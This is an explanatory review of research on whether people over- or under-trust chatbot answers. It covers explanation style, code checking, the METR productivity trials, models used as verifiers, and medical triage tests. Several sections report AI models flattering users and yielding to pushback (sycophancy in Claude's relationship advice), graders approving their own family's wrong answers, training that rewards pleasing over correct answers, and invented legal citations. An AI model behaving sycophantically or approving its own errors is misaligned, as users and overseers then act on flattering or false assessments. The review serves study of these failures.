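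For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third version, of about nine words, stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were least confident in these bare statements and most confident in the long explanations. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations, scoring 54%, compared with 57% for the bare statements.

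Participants also lost accuracy by overruling the model. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

A chatbot's wording can help people judge its answers if developers make it reflect the model's confidence. People thought an answer was much less likely to be correct when its explanation began "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions still did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one, so the warning mainly helps people who can consult another source.

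Friendliness, like length, increases trust, with effects that range from tiny to substantial. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a trivia game in which they saw only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", with the answer hidden. They could either rely on the answer, and win or lose points, or say that they would look it up later. Adding a greeting to the reply raised reliance by 1.7 percentage points on average, and "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.9. These increases were small, but any increase is a mistake because a greeting is not evidence that the answer is correct.

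In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied the whole manner of a chatbot's replies. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right about three of them, and they were free to search the web. For half of the participants, the chatbot gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. The result only just reached statistical significance, and warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. Some of those who rejected the cold chatbot's wrong answer presumably chose a different wrong answer.

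In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant gave all of them false information, in a style that was more conversational for some than for others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State account of the experiment, gives the example of a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

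The experiment also compared four conditions: no help with checking, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that users had to click before going on, and an optional button. Both buttons let users see whether evidence supported the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, although the compulsory version partly guards against that. Like Jones and colleagues' feedback, clicking gave users an outside verdict on the answer. A developer can build such a button for claims about ginger because there is medical evidence to check them against, but there is no comparable evidence on whether the end of a friendship was somebody's fault.

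### Inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with 100 members of the public. Most participants rated ten answers drawn from the doctors and from both groups of AI answers.

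In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones. Their confidence in these guesses was nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They found the AI answers easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers.

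In the second experiment, people who did not know the source of the answers rated accurate AI answers as the most valid, trustworthy and complete. They rated inaccurate AI answers lower, but about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were quite likely to follow the inaccurate ones.

Two features of the study's design make the result less damning than it sounds. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, so the inaccurate group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. Hedrih (2025) also points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that the doctors were contributing to an online forum, so they may not have been giving their best or most thorough answers. One of their replies, on how to tape fingers for American football, is full of typing errors. Participants who preferred a clean paragraph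 from GPT-3, the model in the study, were partly responding to careless writing. That is still a problem for patients, because a doctor's typing is a poor guide to the quality of the medical advice.

### Habitual users

People who use chatbots constantly might get better at judging answers through practice, or worse through habit. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, studied what they call learned dependency, the habit of relying on AI to solve problems. In two experiments, they showed 338 business students and then 563 online workers a patient's original hospital discharge instructions next to an AI-written version. Participants randomly received either an accurate AI version or one with altered medical details, three in the first experiment and six in the second. Half of the participants saw the key passages in bold. Everyone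 then rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

On average, people trusted accurate versions more, but the difference shrank as dependency rose. In the second experiment, people of average dependency trusted the accurate version 0.20 points more than the altered one, and each extra point of dependency reduced this gap by 0.46. By that estimate, someone one point below average would trust the accurate version 0.66 points more, and someone one point above would trust the altered version 0.26 points more. In the first experiment, each extra point reduced the gap by 0.40. Bold type made no difference in either experiment.

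Participants could have caught every altered detail by reading the text beside it, but the most dependent users still distinguished least between good and bad answers.

It is less clear that dependency is the cause. The researchers randomised the errors and the bold type, but they measured dependency with a questionnaire. People who don't read carefully may both lean on AI and miss altered doses. In the first experiment, the questionnaires for trust and dependency overlapped so much that the researchers could not show they measured different things. Nobody in either experiment had to act on the instructions. Jones and colleagues found no sign that five conversations without feedback made people steadily more trusting, so habitual users may have trusted chatbots from the start.

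### When people trust chatbots too little

Researchers have studied the opposite error for longer. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgment, even when people know the machine is more accurate and lose money by ignoring it. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it comes from a machine than when the same advice comes from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) surveys earlier experiments and reports that which tendency appears depends on the context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject.

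The third experiment by Jones and colleagues found both under-reliance (rejecting right answers) and overreliance (accepting wrong ones). On the first four questions, without feedback, people who disagreed with the chatbot in conversation rejected 19% of its right answers and accepted 48% of its wrong ones. With one-line hints, they rejected 75% of right answers and accepted 32% of wrong ones. Reasons made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers and, on questions where they began with a firm view, better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first two experiments, where people were very unsure about the fifth question, reasons for the wrong answer persuaded them just as well as reasons for the right one.

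People also reject right answers because they misjudge what a chatbot can do. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated how hard each question was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, a difficulty rating one standard deviation higher went with nearly 80% lower odds of accepting its answer. When the chatbot was wrong, the same difference went with odds of a correct answer about two and a half times as high. General suspicion, like general trust, seems to have helped with one kind of answer and hurt with the other. However, participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have justified their choice by calling the question hard.

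Researchers often expect aversion to be strongest for subjective questions, because people think of machines as good at sums and bad at feelings. The evidence on chatbots is indirect. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an AI about 10% more for questions involving calculation, and less for subjects such as law and philosophy, even when it expressed the same confidence. This shows which subjects people think suit a machine, but because all the questions had right answers, it doesn't show how people treat questions of taste or value. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers said that a doctor had written them. Consumers in Erlei's market game had a more practical reason for aversion. They avoided language models that were not liable for the outcome.

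People were most likely to accept wrong answers when they were unsure, got an explanation and never learned the outcome. They were most likely to reject right answers when they had a firm view of their own, got an answer without reasons or thought the question was too hard for a chatbot. Someone asking about a marriage might make either mistake. They may start out believing that a machine can't understand feelings, which would make them discount even sensible advice. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style increases trust by suppressing this belief. If the same thing happens with personal advice, the distrust may fade within a few friendly replies, and without feedback it won't return when the advice is bad.

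## Studies of coding and lookup: do people check what can be checked?

Code and facts are the usual examples of chatbot answers that people can check. Being able to check an answer protects people only if they do it and their checks catch the errors that matter.

### Four ways to check code

Suppose a chatbot writes the login page for a small shop's website. The owner's quickest check is to open the page and log in. If that works, the owner knows the page doesn't crash with that password.

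A test goes further by giving the program an input and comparing the result with one that somebody wrote in advance. The right password should open the account, a wrong one should not, and a blank one should produce an error message. Programmers can write hundreds of tests and rerun them after every change, but the tests miss whatever nobody thought of. This is a particular problem for security, because tests mostly show what a program does when people use it as intended, and attackers use it in other ways. The login page could pass all three tests and still let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code instead of a password, if the page runs the fragment as a command.

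In a review, another programmer reads the code. A reviewer who knows about this attack may well spot the flaw, but the shop owner reading the same lines would not.

The strictest check is a formal proof. A programmer writes an exact specification of what the code must do, and software checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. The weak point is the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it.

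METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much automated tests miss. Four maintainers, the programmers who look after a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Nearly all of the changes had already passed automated tests. METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of those that passed. The estimate allows for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted years before.

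Half overestimates how much of the code was faulty, because some of the rejections were for poor style, which wouldn't trouble someone who only wants a program that works. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem, despite passing. The AI systems also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models probably do better.

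Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, so they may fail a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem.

### What developers believed about their own speed

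METR's best-known study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), examined speed. It followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on projects where they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

The developers checked the AI's code. They accepted less than 44% of what it generated, most reported making major changes to clean it up, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output. The work they submitted was of similar quality with and without AI, so checking seems to have kept the AI from lowering the quality of their code.

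Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The participants had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did no better, as economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The tasks that these developers expected to take longer tended to do so, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Becker and colleagues don't explain why the same developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but a likely reason is a lack of feedback. Developers see how long a finished task took, but not how long it would have taken had they made the other choice about using AI. A programmer can therefore check each answer and still be wrong about whether using the chatbot is a good idea. Someone who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice likewise can't see how staying would have turned out.

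The slowdown itself is now history. METR has since collected newer figures, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| METR study | When | People | Their own estimate | Measured change in task time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | February–June 2025 | 16 | 20% less time | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 10 | – | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
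| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 47 | – | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey of technical workers | February–April 2026 | 349 | 3 times as fast | Not measured |

METR (2026) called the data from its second trial unreliable and said the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they would have hated to do without it, presumably the ones where AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to count the hours they spent on any one task.

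The survey, also by METR (2026), has the opposite weakness, because it relies on the kind of self-assessment that was about 40 percentage points too optimistic in the first trial. People reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Developers are very likely faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but there is little reason to think they have become better at estimating the speedup.

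### How often programmers check

The developers in METR's first trial worked on projects with demanding review standards, but ordinary practice seems to be looser. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report. AI wrote 42% of the code they committed (saved to a project's permanent record). Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% always verified it before committing.

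If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of these developers neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it, so distrust alone doesn't ensure that developers check code. Skipping a check isn't necessarily careless, since a developer might reasonably do so for a change to the colour of a button.

The errors are also the kind that a hurried check would miss. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they ran into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". More of them distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), and 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes longer. Nearly right code is harder to catch than plainly broken code because it can pass the tests and fail only once customers are using it.

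A newer survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe suggests that checking is falling behind (reported in Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half said that the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review as the biggest bottleneck in releasing software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% worked somewhere with clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. At 47% of their organisations, AI agents reviewed code that the same agents had written.

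A company that sells AI code review sponsored this survey, so both it and Sonar profit if customers believe that reviewing is in trouble. I still expect the direction of the findings to be right, because AI speeds up writing code without giving reviewers more time, and overloaded reviewers have less time for each change.

### Opening the source

To check a fact, the user opens the link, finds the passage the chatbot relied on, and compares it with the claim, including the date and any conditions in the question. The user also has to judge whether the source is right.

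The comparison is harder than it sounds. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues with warm and neutral chatbots, described earlier, one question asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, though no firm had. There were pages about investments in India by other kinds of company that year, and by global investment firms in other years. A user who opened one of these could easily mistake a real investment for confirmation of the chatbot's answer. Another question asked which country has the most forest per person, and the right answer changed from Suriname to Guyana soon after the experiment.

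People rarely open the sources that AI-generated search summaries cite. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a search produced a summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. They also clicked on search results about half as often as people who saw no summary.

Leaving a source unopened is sometimes reasonable, such as when someone looks up a film's release year for a casual conversation. But a 1% click rate is so low that the searches without a click must include many where the answer mattered. Searches that produce a summary may also differ in other ways from those that don't, which would affect the comparison of clicks.

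People check far more when they are given a tool for it. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside the chatbot and recorded the pages that their 199 participants opened. Eighty-two participants opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 did so for none. The participants knew that a browser extension was tracking them, so they probably checked more than they would in ordinary life.

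Checking varied mostly from person to person. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot checked somewhat more. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference. Participants seem to have been unable to tell which answers were doubtful and therefore most worth checking.

Even people who checked the answers largely ignored the chatbot's sources. Every answer included working links, but these made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened. In this experiment, people who opened more web pages were no more accurate. Looking beyond the chatbot's sources can still be sensible, because an independent page might contradict the chatbot when the source it cited would not. The researchers chose questions on which search results conflict and took the wrong answer options from misleading results, so web search would probably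 do better on ordinary questions.

Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. They also cite an experiment with medical questions in which people who searched the web agreed less blindly with an AI and became more accurate, but still did worse than people who had no AI. A 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots also gave incorrect answers after searching the web themselves.

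Court filings are a clear example of people not checking. Jaidka and Cai note that legal citations fabricated by chatbots have turned up in real court proceedings. Few chatbot answers are easier to check than a citation, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether the case exists. The possible loss is large and checking takes little effort, so it is worth doing by the earlier formula. We can't tell from these incidents how often people fail to check, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer looked up every case and deleted the invented ones.

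### A second chatbot as the check

If people won't check a model's answers, perhaps another model can, though Mochen Yang objected that this is circular. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems, from sudoku to science questions. One model answered each problem, and another marked the answer correct or incorrect.

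They measure success as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73%, so the gain is 13 percentage points. If the checker had accepted 36 of the wrong answers instead, 54 of the 90 accepted answers would be right, or 60%, so the gain would be zero.

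Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to approve a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model. One possible explanation is that the stronger models were already rechecking their work while answering, so another round of the same checking caught few remaining errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families.

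These results partly answer Yang. A second chatbot can be a useful check if it differs enough from the first, while asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" adds little. But the gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where people often have other ways to check. Every problem had a known answer, so the study did not test whether one chatbot can catch another's bad advice on personal matters, such as a marriage.

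The results in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* are less encouraging. Models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same problems, including programming problems. They were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly correct. Developers complain most about these "almost right" answers. Giving the models explicit criteria improved their verdicts.

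Yazan and colleagues found something similar in their experiment. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, unlike those who searched the web, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting other AI tools made no detectable difference, so these tools seem to have been more useful for reassuring people about good answers than for exposing bad ones.

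How much this matters for the organisations whose agents review their own code depends on how the agents do it. Lu and colleagues tested openly available models that were much smaller than today's best and judged answers by reasoning alone. A coding agent can also run the program and its tests, and a failed test is evidence from outside the model. An agent that only rereads its own work is much closer to the arrangement that helped least in the study.

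Models can also help people decide which answers need a careful check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* describes a system that scores each answer with a quick automatic check. It accepts answers that score above one threshold, rejects those that score below another, and sends the rest to a slower, more dependable check, such as an expert or a real-world test. On sudoku puzzles, this roughly halved the number of dependable checks while keeping about the same reliability. The method works only where a dependable check exists.

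### Checkable and checked

In an invented example, a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and a check catches nine errors out of ten. A user who checks every answer acts on an average of one wrong answer, and a user who checks a random half acts on 5.5. A user who checks 1% of the answers, the rate at which people click on the sources of AI summaries, acts on 9.9, almost as many as if no answer could be checked.

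Another advantage of checkable answers is that somebody else can check them. A maintainer can reject a faulty change before it reaches users, and an opposing lawyer can look up an invented case. These checks protect people who didn't check for themselves, though sometimes only after the error has done damage. They depend on the answer reaching someone who will examine it. Nobody reviews a script that someone uses alone to add up their household bills, or a fact that someone looks up, believes and never mentions.

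## Tests of the answers themselves, without users

Unchecked answers do less harm if they are good, so it matters whether chatbots give worse answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. Jason Wei's prediction about easily verified tasks, which is based on how developers train models, gives a reason to expect that they do.

### Two sources of reward

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers improve it by trial and error. They have it attempt a task several times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called a reward, can come from a test or a rating.

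In a test, a program runs the model's code or compares its calculated result with the known answer. Polite wording doesn't affect the score. Tests can still reward the wrong thing, as with the sorting program that always returns an empty list, but a developer who notices the problem can write a better test.

A person rates answers by reading two and picking the better one. People are slow, so developers often train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the score. Developers can also have a model grade answers against written principles. A rating is usually the only reward available for advice about whether to resign, because the developer can't wait to see how the user's career turns out.

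Raters who can't tell which advice is better may choose the answer they like more. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to personal questions, and in each pair one answer gives better advice while the other is more pleasing. The raters recognise the better advice in 30 pairs and choose it. In the other 70 they can't tell, and they choose the pleasing answer 60% of the time. The better advice wins 30 + 28 = 58 comparisons, so training favours it. If they recognise the better advice in only 10 pairs, it wins 10 + 36 = 46, and training favours the pleasing answers. With these invented numbers, that happens whenever raters recognise the better advice in fewer than one pair in six.

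This is a reason to expect sycophancy, since people tend to like being agreed with. But chatbots may still give good advice overall. They learn a great deal about health, money and families from text before any of this training begins, and practice on mathematics may improve their reasoning on other subjects. Wei's prediction is also about the speed of improvement, so a chatbot could be improving slowly at career advice and still be better at it than the friend the user would otherwise have asked.

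### Marking without an answer key

To find out how good the advice is, testers need something to mark it against. They use several substitutes for an answer key:

| Substitute | What the testers do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Score answers against criteria that experts wrote in advance | Anything the experts didn't think of |
| Expert panel | Compare answers with what several experts agreed on | Whether the experts are right |
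| Crowd verdict | Compare answers with the votes of many ordinary people | The other side of the story, if the crowd didn't hear it either |
| Economic model | Calculate what a simulated person should do, given fixed goals | Goals that the model doesn't include |
| Model as grader | Have a language model judge the answers | Errors that the grader shares with the model it is judging |

Testers often combine these. For example, Cheng and colleagues used crowd verdicts from Reddit in their test of 11 models, described in the next section.

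A rubric is most useful when a right answer exists but people can word it in many ways. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of a Microsoft study, used one to mark diagnoses written in free text. Physicians wrote a five-point scale, and a language model applied it. A diagnosis scored 4 if it named the right disease but missed a minor detail that would leave treatment largely the same. It scored 3 if it named the right general type of disease but contained an error that would change the tests or the outlook. Only scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

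The researchers then had physicians mark 112 of the diagnoses. The physicians disagreed with the model about the correctness of only five, and in four of those they thought the model had been too strict. That is good evidence that the marking was accurate, but the marking depended on hospital doctors having already established what was wrong with each patient. A rubric for advice about a marriage could list things that a good answer should mention, but there would be no final diagnosis to compare the answer with.

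### Flattery in Claude's personal guidance

Anthropic measured only whether Claude flattered people, which avoided the question of which advice was right. The company took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed it to about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people sought personal guidance about what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly.

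The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships to users who argue back. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user didn't, and users pushed back more often about relationships (in 21% of conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas). But if pushback were all that mattered, the sycophancy rate would be 10.9% for relationships (0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9) and 10.4% elsewhere, so most of the difference must have other causes. One may be that Claude usually gets only one partner's account. Pushback may also have a stronger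 effect in conversations about relationships.

The comparison may also understate the effect of pushback. A user whom Claude has flattered from the start has little reason to object, so some of the most sycophantic conversations probably fall in the group without pushback.

A Claude model graded Claude, and Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family. If the same leniency applies to flattery, the true rate of flattery is above 9%. The grader also had only the user's side of each story. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

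Anthropic used the results to train its next models. It collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around them. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude rated them against the company's written principles, with the ratings serving as the reward in training.

In a stress test, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this made it harder for the new model to stop flattering. Because the test didn't measure ordinary use, it doesn't show that the 25% rate has fallen to 12.5%. Much else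 changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training. Claude models also did the grading in both the training and the study, so Opus 4.7 may partly have learned what a Claude grader approves of.

A perfect score on a test for sycophancy would not show that a chatbot's advice was good. A chatbot that told every user to stay in their marriage, however much they objected, would not be sycophantic, but it would be a terrible adviser.

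### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

Medicine offers a firmer standard, because doctors have written guidelines for triage, which is sorting patients by how urgently their symptoms need attention. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, does triage. The researchers ran the test in January 2026, within days of the product's launch.

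The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests, which made 60 cases. They wrote 16 variants of each case by changing the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four lettered options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the answer key using published guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and the main results come from the other half.

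ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93% of responses when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within a day or two. But it recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in 52% of the emergencies, and more urgent care in 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home. For home cases without measurements, the latter figure was 95%.

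The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In the published reviews of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one referee objected to so few emergencies supporting such a prominent claim. The referee also noted that 960 responses are not really 960 tests if changing the patient's race or gender barely affects the answer.

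After the first round of reviews, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases, which lowered its under-triage rate across all emergencies to 17% (33 of 192). The lower rate may not be the more useful one, because someone with stroke symptoms may well call an ambulance without asking a chatbot, while someone whose inhaler has only partly worked is more likely to ask whether to wait until morning.

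The test also examined a notice that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. The notice seemed to appear erratically. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to the three highest-risk scenarios, 23 of 96 responses to the next three, and 2 of 32 responses to the scenario with the lowest risk. Girish Nadkarni, the paper's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the notice appeared more reliably when the risk was lower, but the lowest-risk scenario doesn't fit that pattern. In one of the highest-risk scenarios, the notice appeared every time when test results were left out and never when they were included, although the results had no obvious bearing on the danger. An unpredictable notice is arguably as bad as one that appears more often when the risk is lower, because nobody can learn when to rely on it.

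### Retesting the triage result

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a publication for British doctors, that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompts were unusual in that they listed symptoms and history under headings, told the chatbot to use only that information, and required it to answer with a letter even where it would normally ask a question. When referees made a similar criticism, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy descriptions should make the task easier, so real patients would be unlikely to get better results.

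Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested that reply. They gave the basic version of the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't include ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. They kept the medical facts the same but changed how the patient described them and how the model had to answer. On the asthma and diabetes emergencies, under-triage varied a great deal:

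| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original headings | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original headings | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write | One letter only | 21% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 50% |

The answers were less alarming than the rise to 50% suggests. Two language models converted each free-text answer to a letter, and every emergency they marked as under-triaged got the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The advice was typically more urgent than that. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the tested models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A patient with a meter at home would have the readings within minutes. About 60%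 of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the patient had not yet supplied, and a one-message test cannot assess what happens after the patient supplies it.

Changing the format doesn't always shift the results in the same direction. In an earlier part of the study, with an asthma case the researchers had prepared, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't tell how much of any difference came from the advice and how much from the way it was marked.

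They also found disagreement about the answer key. A physician reviewed 15 answers whose marks were in dispute and chose an urgency within the original key's accepted range for only six. The physician did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. But ChatGPT Health's errors on the version with measurements are hard to excuse. It missed the emergency in 13 of 16 responses, even though the measurements included low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as warnings that breathing may soon fail.

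So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, and the retest doesn't provide a better one because it tested different models. The retest does show that a chatbot's safety score can depend as much on the form of the test as on the chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before testers grade its advice. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for family doctors, Lin likewise argues that health chatbots need to get much better at asking patients for information.

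The chatbots' stated confidence does not help identify their bad answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases and asked each for a confidence rating. The chatbots gave high ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

### Difficult diagnoses

A Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), had a much more favourable result. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians who could consult reference works correctly diagnosed 36%, according to the technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 80% of more ordinary emergency department cases, about 1.7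 times the physicians' rate.

In the 2025 version, each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The system or the physician could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If a test wasn't in the file, this model invented a result consistent with the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test wouldn't help. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. MAI-DxO had one language model play five doctors, including one who looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objected to wasteful tests.

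The comparison with physicians is less one-sided than the scores of 83% and 36% make it look. Specialists, often working in teams, usually handle cases this difficult, and IT之家 notes that the study did not include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would recover any better, though Microsoft plans a hospital study. The journal's cases also all have a known diagnosis, so the test leaves out patients whose illness was never explained. It also leaves out the many people with minor complaints, such as an ordinary headache.

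The Microsoft and ChatGPT Health results don't contradict each other. MAI-DxO could ask questions and order scans, while ChatGPT Health had to answer at once in the triage test. MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while ChatGPT Health ran on the smaller GPT-5 mini. Diagnosis and triage are also different skills. In one response, ChatGPT Health correctly said that the symptoms looked like early diabetic ketoacidosis but wrongly recommended waiting up to 48 hours.

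Both tests also supplied the medical facts in clinical language. Results can be quite different in trials with real users, where patients have to describe their own symptoms.

### Financial advice against an economic model

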